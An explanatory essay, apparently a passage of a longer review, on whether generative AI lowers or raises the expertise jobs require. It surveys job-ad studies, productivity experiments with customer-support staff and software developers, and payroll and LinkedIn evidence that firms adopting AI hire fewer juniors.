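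The scores behind these labels come from Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, researchers at King's College London and the AI Objectives Institute. They analysed hundreds of millions of job ads from 39 countries, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The number of ads fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Ads fell more in countries with strict employment protection, perhaps because firms hesitate to hire people they may be unable to dismiss later. However, a sample of 39 countries has limited power to detect such differences between countries, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of this kind of research.

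The effect on pay depended on which tasks AI could do. Advertised pay rose in jobs where AI could do the routine tasks, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the increase as slight over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. King's College London reports that pay fell in jobs where AI could do the specialised tasks, such as junior software engineering, while *AI Exposure Scores* reports that pay in such jobs stagnated.

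PwC compares its two groups using ads from six countries with long data series.

| Change up to 2025 | Professionalised jobs | Democratised jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of skills requested, since 2018 | +68% | +33% |
| Average advertised pay, since 2021 | +37% | +26% |
| Number of ads, since 2018 | +39% | +17% |

The pay figures fit Autor and Thompson's theory, but the job numbers don't. If professionalised jobs need scarcer expertise, employment in them should grow more slowly than in democratised jobs, but the number of ads for them grew more than twice as fast. Klein Teeselink and Carey's job results don't fit the theory either. *AI Exposure Scores* reports that they found job losses where AI could do the expert tasks, which is where the theory predicts growth.

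One possible reason is that Autor and Thompson measured changes over almost 40 years. People may need several years to notice that a job has become easier to enter and then move into it, while employers can cut vacancies within months. A second is that ads measure hiring plans, so a growing occupation with little staff turnover may post fewer ads than a stable one that people keep leaving. A third is that professionalised jobs are gaining work as well as losing it. They added skills twice as fast as democratised jobs, and Autor and Thompson found that occupations with new tasks tend to gain both pay and jobs. If professionalised jobs are gaining work, the growth may have little to do with how difficult the tasks that AI left behind are.

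PwC illustrates its two groups with the arrival of spreadsheets in the 1980s. In its account, spreadsheets took over the harder parts of bookkeepers' and accounting clerks' work, which democratised those jobs and steadily reduced their numbers. Financial analysts used the same software for more complex analysis, so their jobs became professionalised and their numbers rose.

Accounting clerks, however, are Autor and Thompson's main example of a job that became more expert. PwC also finds that the number of clerks fell, but it classifies the job the opposite way, even though it cites Autor and Thompson's theory as its source. Clerks' real pay rose 39%, which supports Autor and Thompson's classification, because pay should not have risen that much in a job that had lost its hardest tasks. The growth in financial analyst jobs is easier to explain by demand. Cheaper analysis made new kinds of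 it worthwhile, and firms hired more people to do it.

Managers of child care services illustrate the theory better, though PwC treats them as an exception. AI can help them with budgets and government rules, which are among the more expert parts of the job. Job ads for these managers have more than doubled since 2019, while their advertised pay has risen by only 8%.

### Why software ads ask for more

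PwC labels software development as work that AI is making less expert, yet employers now ask software developers for more experience. The simplest explanation is that PwC's label depends on an estimate of what AI can do, whereas the experience employers ask for also depends on how many people apply. Most of the shift toward more experience in software job ads also came too early to be a response to ChatGPT.

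Another answer is that AI makes a junior developer's job easier and a senior developer's harder, a difference hidden by the single label "developer". Autor and Thompson point out that basic coding is specialised work for a junior developer and a minor task for a senior engineer. If basic coding has a difficulty of 6 and a junior's tasks score 2, 4 and 6, the average difficulty falls from 4 to 3 once AI does the coding. For a senior whose tasks score 6, 8 and 10, the average rises from 8 to 9.

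An employer in this position may see little reason to hire juniors, whom it mainly hired to write code. The average experience required in its ads then rises simply because the junior ads are gone. Klein Teeselink and Carey's example fits this explanation, since it concerns junior engineers specifically. To test it properly, researchers would need separate task lists for junior and senior developers, which O\*NET does not provide.

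AI may also create difficult tasks as it removes others. In the earlier example of a job with tasks scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 for difficulty, the average falls to 3 if AI takes the two hardest. If the worker must now also check the AI's output, a task scored 9, the average returns to 5 and the hardest task is harder than before. A label based only on the tasks AI can take over would still class this job as democratised. PwC's own data suggest that new demands are being added, because even ads for democratised jobs listed a third more skills in 2025 than in 2018, though the longer lists may reflect longer ads.

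The scores may also be wrong for some occupations. PwC left out 40 occupations because the data for ranking their expertise were not good enough. Of the 380 job categories it classified, 74 are professionalised, 125 are democratised and 181 have low exposure. More than half of advertised jobs fall into a third of the categories, so a mistake about one large occupation, such as software development, could shift the headline shares noticeably.

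For beginners, I would put most weight on the difference between junior and senior work, but it leads to an awkward conclusion.

 A job can become easier to do and harder to get at the same time.

### Who could newly do the job

In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (2026), Harvard economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger estimate how many more people could do each job with AI's help. They use large language models to score the expertise required for each of the 19,265 tasks that O\*NET lists for 923 occupations, with high scores for tasks that need long training or a licence. They then consider two ways AI could lower the expertise a job requires. It could do a task entirely, removing it from the job, or it could help a person do a task that would otherwise be too difficult. For example, a paralegal might use AI to draft documents that once needed a lawyer, and a nurse practitioner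 might use it for parts of a diagnosis.

The result is a new, usually lower, expertise requirement for each occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the workers who meet the new requirement but not the old one, and call this number the "potential supply shift". Their measure of productivity, the "potential productivity gain", adds up the time AI could save on each task, weighted by the task's frequency and importance. Occupations with almost the same exposure score can differ widely in how many new people could enter them.

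The potential productivity gain rises almost steadily with the expertise of the occupation. The number of newly eligible workers also rises, but drops sharply among the most expert occupations because few people are close to qualifying for them. In a group of 1,000 workers, for example, 300 might meet an expertise requirement of 6 and 150 a requirement of 7, but only 12 a requirement of 9 and two a requirement of 10. If AI lowered a requirement from 7 to 6, 150 more people would qualify, compared with only 10 more if it lowered one from 10 to 9. The jobs that open up most are therefore skilled jobs somewhat below the top.

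Hosseini and Lichtinger put both measures into a model of the whole labour market. Workers in the most expert occupations gain most, since AI makes them more productive and few newcomers can compete with them. People in the upper middle also become more productive, but lose some of the premium they earned for scarce skills. Pay at the bottom rises a little because some workers move up and fewer remain in those jobs. The productivity gains increase inequality between occupations by more than easier entry reduces it.

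In a second version of the model, changing occupation takes time and is harder when the new work is less familiar. A nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer. Easier entry then reduces long-run inequality between occupations by about 9%, and around 80% of that effect occurs within nine years. If that pace is roughly right, the job ads posted since ChatGPT's release cover too few years to show the employment growth that Autor and Thompson's theory predicts for democratised jobs.

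These are estimates of who could do a job, and employers may not hire those people. The newly eligible workers also may not be beginners. If AI lets paralegals do more of a lawyer's work, employers may prefer a paralegal with 10 years at a law firm to a new graduate, so a lower barrier could increase competition for entry-level jobs.

The estimates also depend on language models' judgements about how much AI would help, which Hosseini and Lichtinger say are hard to validate. They did find, in usage data from Anthropic, that the tasks rated as automatable tend to be the ones people delegate to AI. Their expertise scores also agree closely with Klein Teeselink and Carey's, but those came from language models too, so both sets of scores could share the same errors.

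### Learning the hard tasks

The theory treats a job as a list of separate tasks, which several economists think misses how the tasks affect one another. Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that people do the remaining tasks better when they have more time for them. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can give more care to strategy, so her work may become more valuable even if the strategy is no harder than before. *AI Exposure Scores* describes research by Demirer and colleagues, who treat production as a sequence of steps and show that how easily a job can be automated depends partly on which steps are next to each other.

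Employers can also redesign a job once AI does part of it. Gans explains that if AI starts to read scans, a hospital could have its radiologists both advise other doctors and monitor the AI, or it could give the monitoring to a separate specialist. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate its tasks in this way. The hospital's choice could decide whether there is a job for a beginner, because a monitoring role might suit someone newly qualified, while a combined role would probably go to an experienced doctor.

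Professions with a career ladder divide tasks by seniority. A first-year associate doesn't do everything a partner does, so it's wrong to assume that entry-level workers do all the tasks in their occupation. In the job with tasks of difficulty 2, 4, 6 and 8, a beginner might do only the first two, learn the third under supervision, and reach the fourth after several years. If AI takes over the two easiest tasks, the senior staff still do demanding work and may earn more for it. The beginner can't yet do either of the remaining tasks, so the firm has to train her on something else or not hire her.

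Autor and Thompson assume that the supply of expertise is fixed, so their model cannot show the loss of easy tasks reducing the number of future experts. This assumption is reasonable for a study of who can do a job today, but it matters much more over a whole career, because people may learn the hard tasks by doing the easy ones. If so, losing the easy tasks will leave fewer people able to do the hard ones in ten years, and employers will face a shortage that the model does not predict.

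## Can a beginner using AI do a senior's work?

Hosseini and Lichtinger assume in their estimates that AI can help people with tasks that would otherwise be too hard for them. Experiments can test this by comparing workers who have an AI tool with similar workers who don't. In most of the early experiments, beginners and weaker performers gained the most, which narrowed the gap between them and their best colleagues. Some later studies of software developers have found the opposite.

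### Support staff with an AI assistant

The most detailed early evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support workers at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat for small-business owners in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong.

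The workers used an AI assistant built on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Its developer trained it further on past customer chats and gave extra weight to those handled by top performers. During a chat, the assistant linked to internal documents and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. It made no suggestions on topics where it had too little data.

The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team got access in different months. This let the researchers compare those who had the tool with those still waiting. Managers chose who went first and may have favoured their best people. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using the date the first person in each team got access. The effect on speed was almost identical.

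With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour, up from about two. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour, and their customers were slightly less satisfied, perhaps because these workers accepted quick suggestions when they could have written better replies themselves. Gains were also largest for workers in their first month, while those with more than a year's service gained nothing.

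New workers resolved about 1.8 problems an hour at the start, with or without the assistant. Those with it reached 2.5 in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it, and were resolving more than three after five months.

On these figures, a beginner with AI can match an experienced colleague without it. But it takes only months to become experienced in this job, and industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. The gap between a first-year lawyer and a partner is much greater. An employer can also give the tool to experienced workers. Workers who received the assistant in their fifth month began improving faster too, so the beginners' lead over them came partly from getting it earlier.

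When occasional technical failures took the assistant offline for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, workers still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had ever used it. This suggests they had not merely been copying its suggestions. The benefit was small when a failure came one month after a worker got the tool and larger after three months. It appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

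Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that these workers had learned from the assistant, but the evidence is thin. Outages were rare, the chats during them may have been unusual, and the researchers could measure only how long a chat lasted, not whether it solved the problem. Some experiments with students, which measure learning directly, have found that AI harms it.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work.

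### When the user has to choose

Two other early experiments found that AI narrowed the gap. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to people doing professional writing tasks online. They wrote faster and better, and the weaker writers improved most. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants in 2023, and again the weaker performers gained most on tasks the model could do well. The researchers also set a task beyond the model's ability, on which consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

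*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for results like these. Weaker workers catch up when the AI contains expertise they lack, as in the call centre, or when its output is reliably good. In an e-commerce experiment, for example, inexperienced sales staff gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. Weaker workers fall behind when they have to decide which output to trust. In a study of entrepreneurs in Kenya, an AI assistant gave open-ended business advice, and owners had to choose which parts to act on. Those who were already doing well benefited more.

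This explanation came after the results, so we would expect it to fit them. But it also predicts that as AI tools do more of a task and leave the user more to judge, the advantage should move towards people with experience. Software development is the best place to check this, because its tools have gone from completing single lines of code to carrying out whole assignments.

### Software developers before agents

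*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot. The version tested, from 2022 and 2023, suggested code as the developer typed. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests (finished pieces of code submitted for a colleague's review).

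The estimate has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result was statistically significant by itself. The estimate also excludes a second Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after a large round of layoffs. Including it would lower the combined figure to 21%.

Only Microsoft supplied data on developers' grade and length of service. Recent hires were more likely to adopt Copilot than longer-serving colleagues (82% against 72%), and both recent hires and developers in lower grades seemed to gain more from it. However, "recent" means less than the median length of service at Microsoft, so the group includes experienced people who had just changed employer. Using Copilot also required little judgement, since a developer could read a short suggestion in seconds and reject it.

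In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and let some of them use the AI tools the company had in summer 2024. Those with AI were about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who spent more of their day coding were faster with AI. Time spent coding measures practice rather than seniority, because many senior engineers write little code.

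The clearest evidence against the early pattern comes from *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026). They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to about 31 million contributions to open-source projects from 2019 through 2024. They then compared each American developer's output across quarters. Moving from no AI use to the national average of about 29% of functions was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits, which are saved changes to the code. Senior developers' commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant change, although newcomers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%.

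Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers understand AI-written code faster and notice more of its mistakes. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They measured experience by years of activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, so their early-career group probably includes students and hobbyists. Commits are also a rough measure of productivity, because a beginner who uses AI to finish in one commit what used to take three would appear less productive.

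The tools in this study overlap with those Cui and colleagues tested, so the tools alone can't explain the different results. The setting may matter more. At a company, managers choose suitable tasks for a junior developer and coworkers review the code. In open-source projects, beginners often have to decide for themselves what to work on and whether the AI's code is good.

*AI and jobs*, a review of the wider literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, fits this reading. It finds that novices tend to benefit more on simple tasks and that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

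### Experienced developers, 2025 and 2026

Developers who know a project well are a hard test for AI because they already have the knowledge it would otherwise supply. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 such developers for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects were large and had strict quality standards. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

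Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

This trial included no beginners, though people often cite it as evidence about seniority. Its details partly support the older finding that AI helps experts less. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. A newcomer to the same project might have saved time, but would have been less able to tell which suggestions to reject.

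METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

| Developers | Period | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
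| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, but the true gains were probably larger than the estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, partly for the same reason and partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people for which AI helped most. METR also found it hard to record working time when developers ran several agents at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

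Surveys can reach the enthusiasts who avoid such trials. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

Together, the two trials show that experienced developers went from losing time with AI to probably saving it within about a year. The early conclusion that experts have little to gain from AI therefore seems to apply only to the early tools. METR has no comparable figures for beginners, who may have gained more or less than experienced developers over the same period.

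### Juniors and seniors with agents

Less experienced developers at Microsoft were keener than their senior colleagues to adopt the autocomplete version of Copilot. The pattern reversed with Copilot CLI, which the company introduced in early 2026 along with another coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), the odds that engineers in the two most junior grades would try Copilot CLI were 13% and 14% lower than for mid-level engineers. More senior engineers were more likely to try it, and managers were no different from the mid-level group.

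The differences are small, and trying a tool doesn't necessarily mean benefiting from it, but the engineers' comments suggest a reason for them. One engineer thought that agents suited experienced developers, who can divide a job into small pieces and check the results, and doubted that they would work as well for juniors who "don't know what they don't know". Several senior engineers said that agents let them hand over coding while they carried on with design, reviews and coordination. A junior whose whole job is coding has less other work to do while an agent writes the code.

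*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes this kind of supervision, based on observations of 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience and a survey of 99 developers. The developers planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and watched them closely, although they did not always read every line of code. They used agents for simple and repetitive tasks and kept complex ones, such as the core logic of a business application, for themselves. Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2025, so developers probably keep less of the work for themselves now.

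Juniors may find planning and checking harder, but some of them are cautious too. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of 20 developers, seniors gave the AI detailed instructions for small units of work and insisted on changes short enough to review. Juniors did much the same when they knew the code, and one said they would not give AI a task they could not do alone. Juniors were less sure than seniors of their ability to code without AI, and their confidence in judging AI-written code ranged from 2 to 5 out of 5, compared with 3 to 5 for seniors. The sample is small and the ratings are self-reported, and a confident junior may not have noticed mistakes in the code.

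None of these studies randomly assigned agents to beginners and seniors and compared their work on the same tasks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (January 2026) noted that there was little evidence on how developers with different levels of experience use agents in real projects. The case that agents favour seniors therefore rests on adoption patterns, developers' opinions and economic theory.

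### The supervision threshold

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains the advantage of experience using the "supervision threshold", an idea he developed with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. AI can do tasks below the threshold with very little human oversight. These include drafting a standard confidentiality agreement, researching competitors from public information and writing a script to tidy data. Tasks above it need judgement, for example to realise that an unusual business structure calls for a custom contract, or that AI-written code contains a subtle security flaw.

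People skilled enough to supervise AI can use it to do far more work than they could alone, but anyone less skilled has to compete with it. The skill required rises as AI improves, so each year's beginners have to learn more before they can usefully direct it.

Garicano describes the threshold as sharp, which is probably too simple. A first-year associate may be able to check that every case in a memo exists but unable to see that the memo overlooks a better argument. She would be above the threshold for one part of the review and below it for another. Agent use among Microsoft engineers also changes gradually from grade to grade.

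*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models how AI affects people with different amounts of knowledge. Everyone has the same amount of time, and each project presents a problem that a person must solve to complete it. If she doesn't know enough, she can ask someone who knows more, but this takes up the other person's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore do the routine work, and more knowledgeable people handle the problems the others can't solve. The model then adds AI with a fixed level of knowledge. Non-autonomous AI can only give advice, while autonomous AI can also take on projects itself.

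Suppose a beginner can solve three problems in ten, the AI eight and a senior nine (the numbers are invented). If the AI can only advise, the beginner solves eight in ten with its help, without using any of the senior's time. The senior still solves nine, and fewer people need her advice.

If the AI is autonomous, the senior can use it in place of beginners. Suppose each question takes her a fifth of the time she would need to do the whole project. Beginners need help with seven projects in ten, so she can support about seven projects in the time she would need to do one herself. AI agents need help with only two in ten, so she can support 25. A beginner can't take over the senior's role, because any problem too hard for the AI is also too hard for the beginner.

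In the full model, which also determines wages and who does which job, AI that can only advise still mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, and autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a government that restricted AI to giving advice would reduce both inequality and output.

How autonomous AI affects beginners depends on how capable it is. If it is about as capable as the people who do routine work, the best experts switch to supervising AI, and the most capable routine workers move up into advisory jobs. The least knowledgeable workers lose because they have to compete with AI and get help from weaker advisers. If AI is as capable as the advisers, the least knowledgeable people gain from cheap expert help, while the weakest advisers move down into routine work.

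The first of these cases is close to what PwC calls seniorisation, except that only the most knowledgeable juniors get the senior work. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers who handle mergers reported that AI let juniors spend more time on clients and legal analysis. They also cite researchers who found that junior analysts in investment banking were becoming more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors. Both findings predate the spread of today's agents.

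The model assumes that whoever can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help. Real AI systems often give wrong answers that look right, so a senior may have to check all of their work. If checking a project takes as long as answering a question about it, the senior in the example can supervise only five AI projects instead of 25. She would do better with human beginners who know when to ask, because she could support seven of their projects. Checking is usually quicker than that, but the advantage of agents still depends heavily on knowing which results to trust.

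### Producing the work and judging it

Most of these experiments measure output, such as problems resolved, pull requests completed or commits made. A beginner can match a senior on these measures without being able to tell whether the work is good. For example, the legal drafts in Vals AI's tests can pass for senior work, but most lack something that a trainee would have to identify on her own.

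In the call centre, beginners rarely needed that kind of judgement. The developer had trained the assistant on the chats of successful workers, it made no suggestions on topics it had too little data on, and the customer's next message often showed whether a suggestion had worked. Following it closely worked well there. Workers who did so in their first month gained about 25% in productivity, against 10% for those who followed it least. The consultants whose task was beyond the model would have reached wrong answers by doing the same.

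Experience doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI. The developers in METR's first trial were experts in their projects, yet they believed AI had sped up their work when it had slowed it down. The best support workers followed the assistant more often over the months, even though their customers were slightly less satisfied. Senior workers can usually recognise a bad answer if they check for one, but AI makes it tempting to skip the check.

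An employer can make up for some of what a beginner lacks by choosing tasks on which the AI is reliable, running automatic tests on code or having a senior review the results. A beginner with AI may well then produce work that used to come from someone with several more years of experience, but the reviewer has taken on part of the senior's job. Cui and colleagues counted the extra pull requests but not the hours spent reviewing them. At Microsoft, they found about 23% more reviewer comments per request with Copilot, though the estimate was too noisy to rule out no change.

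## Are fewer beginners being hired, and is AI the cause?

A tool that makes beginners more productive can still lead employers to hire fewer of them. Economists call a new technology "seniority-biased" if it lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. Since 2022, young Americans have had more trouble getting jobs in the occupations that AI could affect most, such as software development and customer service. Most researchers accept this, but they disagree about how much of it AI caused.

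### Young workers on the payroll

The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They published a first version in August 2025 and a substantial revision a year later. They use records from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Eloundou's group, and report six facts:

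- they see no sign that AI has destroyed jobs across the whole economy;
- employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three, and experienced workers show no comparable gap;
- the gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025;
- firms are hiring fewer young people, and are not losing or dismissing more of them;
- the decline is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and absent where they mostly use it for help;
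- base pay has changed much less than employment.

The 19% comes from two simpler figures. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment is therefore 0.89 times its starting level in the exposed occupations and 1.10 times in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so the exposed occupations have about 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had grown as much as the others.

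The 19% shortfall doesn't mean that 19% of young people lost a job or failed to get one, because it can also reflect moves between occupations. Suppose 100 graduates would normally have become accountants and 100 would have become nurses, but ten of the would-be accountants go into nursing instead. Accounting then has 90 beginners and nursing has 110, an 18% shortfall in accounting relative to nursing, although everyone has a job. In the ADP sample, the exposed occupations held about 57% of the age group's jobs in 2022, and growth in other occupations made up for most of their decline. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, though employment grew in every older age group, including by 11% among 35- to 40-year-olds. However, the move into nursing reduces the supply of future accountants as much as unemployment would.

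After 2022, fewer young people left their jobs in both exposed and less exposed occupations. The employment gap between the two opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Those who already had a junior post were therefore fairly safe, while those still looking for one had fewer openings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's records of how people use Claude in each occupation to separate automation, such as asking for a finished piece of code, from assistance, such as asking for comments on code the user has written. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of automating requests was one standard deviation higher. The association weakened with each older age group and was close to zero for workers over 40. In occupations where people used AI more for help, employment grew slightly faster for workers aged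 41 and over and at about the same rate as elsewhere for young workers.

They also scored occupations for codified knowledge, mainly by the formal education a job requires, and for tacit knowledge, mainly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. This would make sense if AI can do much of what graduates learn from textbooks but less of what they later learn from colleagues. However, the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, which overlaps heavily with the codified-knowledge score. The result for tacit knowledge remains significant with the same control.

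### Trends, degrees and national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them, partly because employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. In a longer sample that starts in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, when office work held up better than most jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, which was roughly gone by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. The researchers argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level, whereas this decline went on for more than three years.

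The averages support the AI explanation less than that argument suggests. The relative decline was about 5.4 points a year from mid-2020 to November 2022 and about 4.7 points a year since then. AI may have prolonged a decline that would otherwise have ended, but the decline did not speed up on average after ChatGPT appeared.

Differences in education also make it hard to isolate the effect of AI. Young people's employment fell by about 18 points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, this gap shrinks to 9 points, and in the sample that starts in 2021 it shrinks to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, employers would have become warier of them regardless of AI, and the smaller figures are more accurate. But if AI is particularly good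 at what universities teach, graduate jobs are doing worse because of AI, and controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They found a similar divergence in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so the schooling of graduates can't be the whole explanation.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, shows a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed occupations, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which include law firms, software companies and banks, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. The 19% figure therefore doesn't represent the whole American economy well, but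 it may be reasonable for the professions.

The revision revealed another weakness. The headline figures in earlier versions, 13% and then 16%, came from comparing jobs within the same firm, which rules out anything that affects all of a firm's staff. After the researchers improved their data processing, these estimates pointed the same way but depended more on how they set up the analysis. The 19% figure does not come from a within-firm comparison. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that this raises legitimate questions about how much AI is responsible for and how well the sample represents the economy.

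### Firms that hire AI integrators

An occupation's exposure score is the same whether or not a firm uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, last revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger try to identify the firms that do use it. Their data come from the LinkedIn profiles of about 66 million workers at 281,111 American firms and from almost 200 million job ads.

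They first searched the ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", which appeared in about 603,000 of them. A language model then picked out about 132,000 ads for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one of these ads, which gives 10,433 adopters, or 3.7% of the firms. Adopters average 546 employees, compared with 108 for the other firms. Firms whose staff use chatbots but that never advertised for an integrator count as non-adopters, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

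The researchers compare the two kinds of firm with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that junior employment falls by 3% at adopters and rises by 6% at other firms. The estimated effect of adoption is the difference between these changes, a fall of 9 percentage points. Measuring each group against its own past removes permanent differences such as size, and subtracting the other firms' change removes the effect of events that hit both groups equally. The method assumes that junior employment would have followed parallel trends in the two groups without AI adoption. The trends were parallel from 2015 to 2022, which makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it for later years.

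Junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change around ChatGPT's release. Comparing juniors with seniors inside each firm gave about the same result. Among juniors, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed. The decline in junior employment was larger for graduates of mid-ranking universities than for those from the most and least prestigious ones.

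As in the payroll data, the decline in junior jobs came from slower hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter than they otherwise would have, which they describe as a fall of about 80% from an average of five. But that average seems to cover all the firms in the sample, not just adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the reduction was probably closer to 25%. A cut of 80% would have shrunk their junior workforce by far more than 9%.

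The timing of the decline is harder to attribute to AI. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator ad, so fewer than 5% of the eventual adopters had done so by the end of 2022. Yet junior employment at adopters as a group started falling in the first quarter of 2023. The researchers suggest that firms acted in anticipation, because skipping a hire now is cheaper than dismissing someone later. They cite a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause hiring as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. When they measure time from each firm's first integrator ad, junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after the ad and is 8% lower after eight quarters. This pattern fits the AI explanation better, although a firm that recruits an AI integrator may be reorganising in other ways at the same time.

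Hosseini and Lichtinger also explain how AI can help juniors most, as in the call-centre experiment, and still reduce demand for them. Suppose a firm needs 400 hours of junior work a week, enough for ten people. AI does 100 of those hours and makes juniors a fifth faster at the rest, which now takes 250 hours, so about six people are enough. If AI also lets juniors do 100 hours of work that seniors used to do, the firm needs nearly nine. An experiment that gives people a fixed task measures only how much faster they get. The theory assumes that the firm's total output stays the same, but cheaper work could bring in more clients.

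They looked for these changes in about 355,000 ads from 1,000 firms, using a language model to match each ad to tasks in O\*NET. At firms adopting AI, tasks that AI can do became rarer in junior ads but not in senior ones, though the decline in junior ads is only marginally significant. They found no sign that tasks typical of senior ads had moved into junior ads. The estimates don't rule out a modest shift, but this is some evidence against seniorisation, because if AI were shifting senior work to beginners, one would expect to see it at the firms adopting AI.

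### Interest rates

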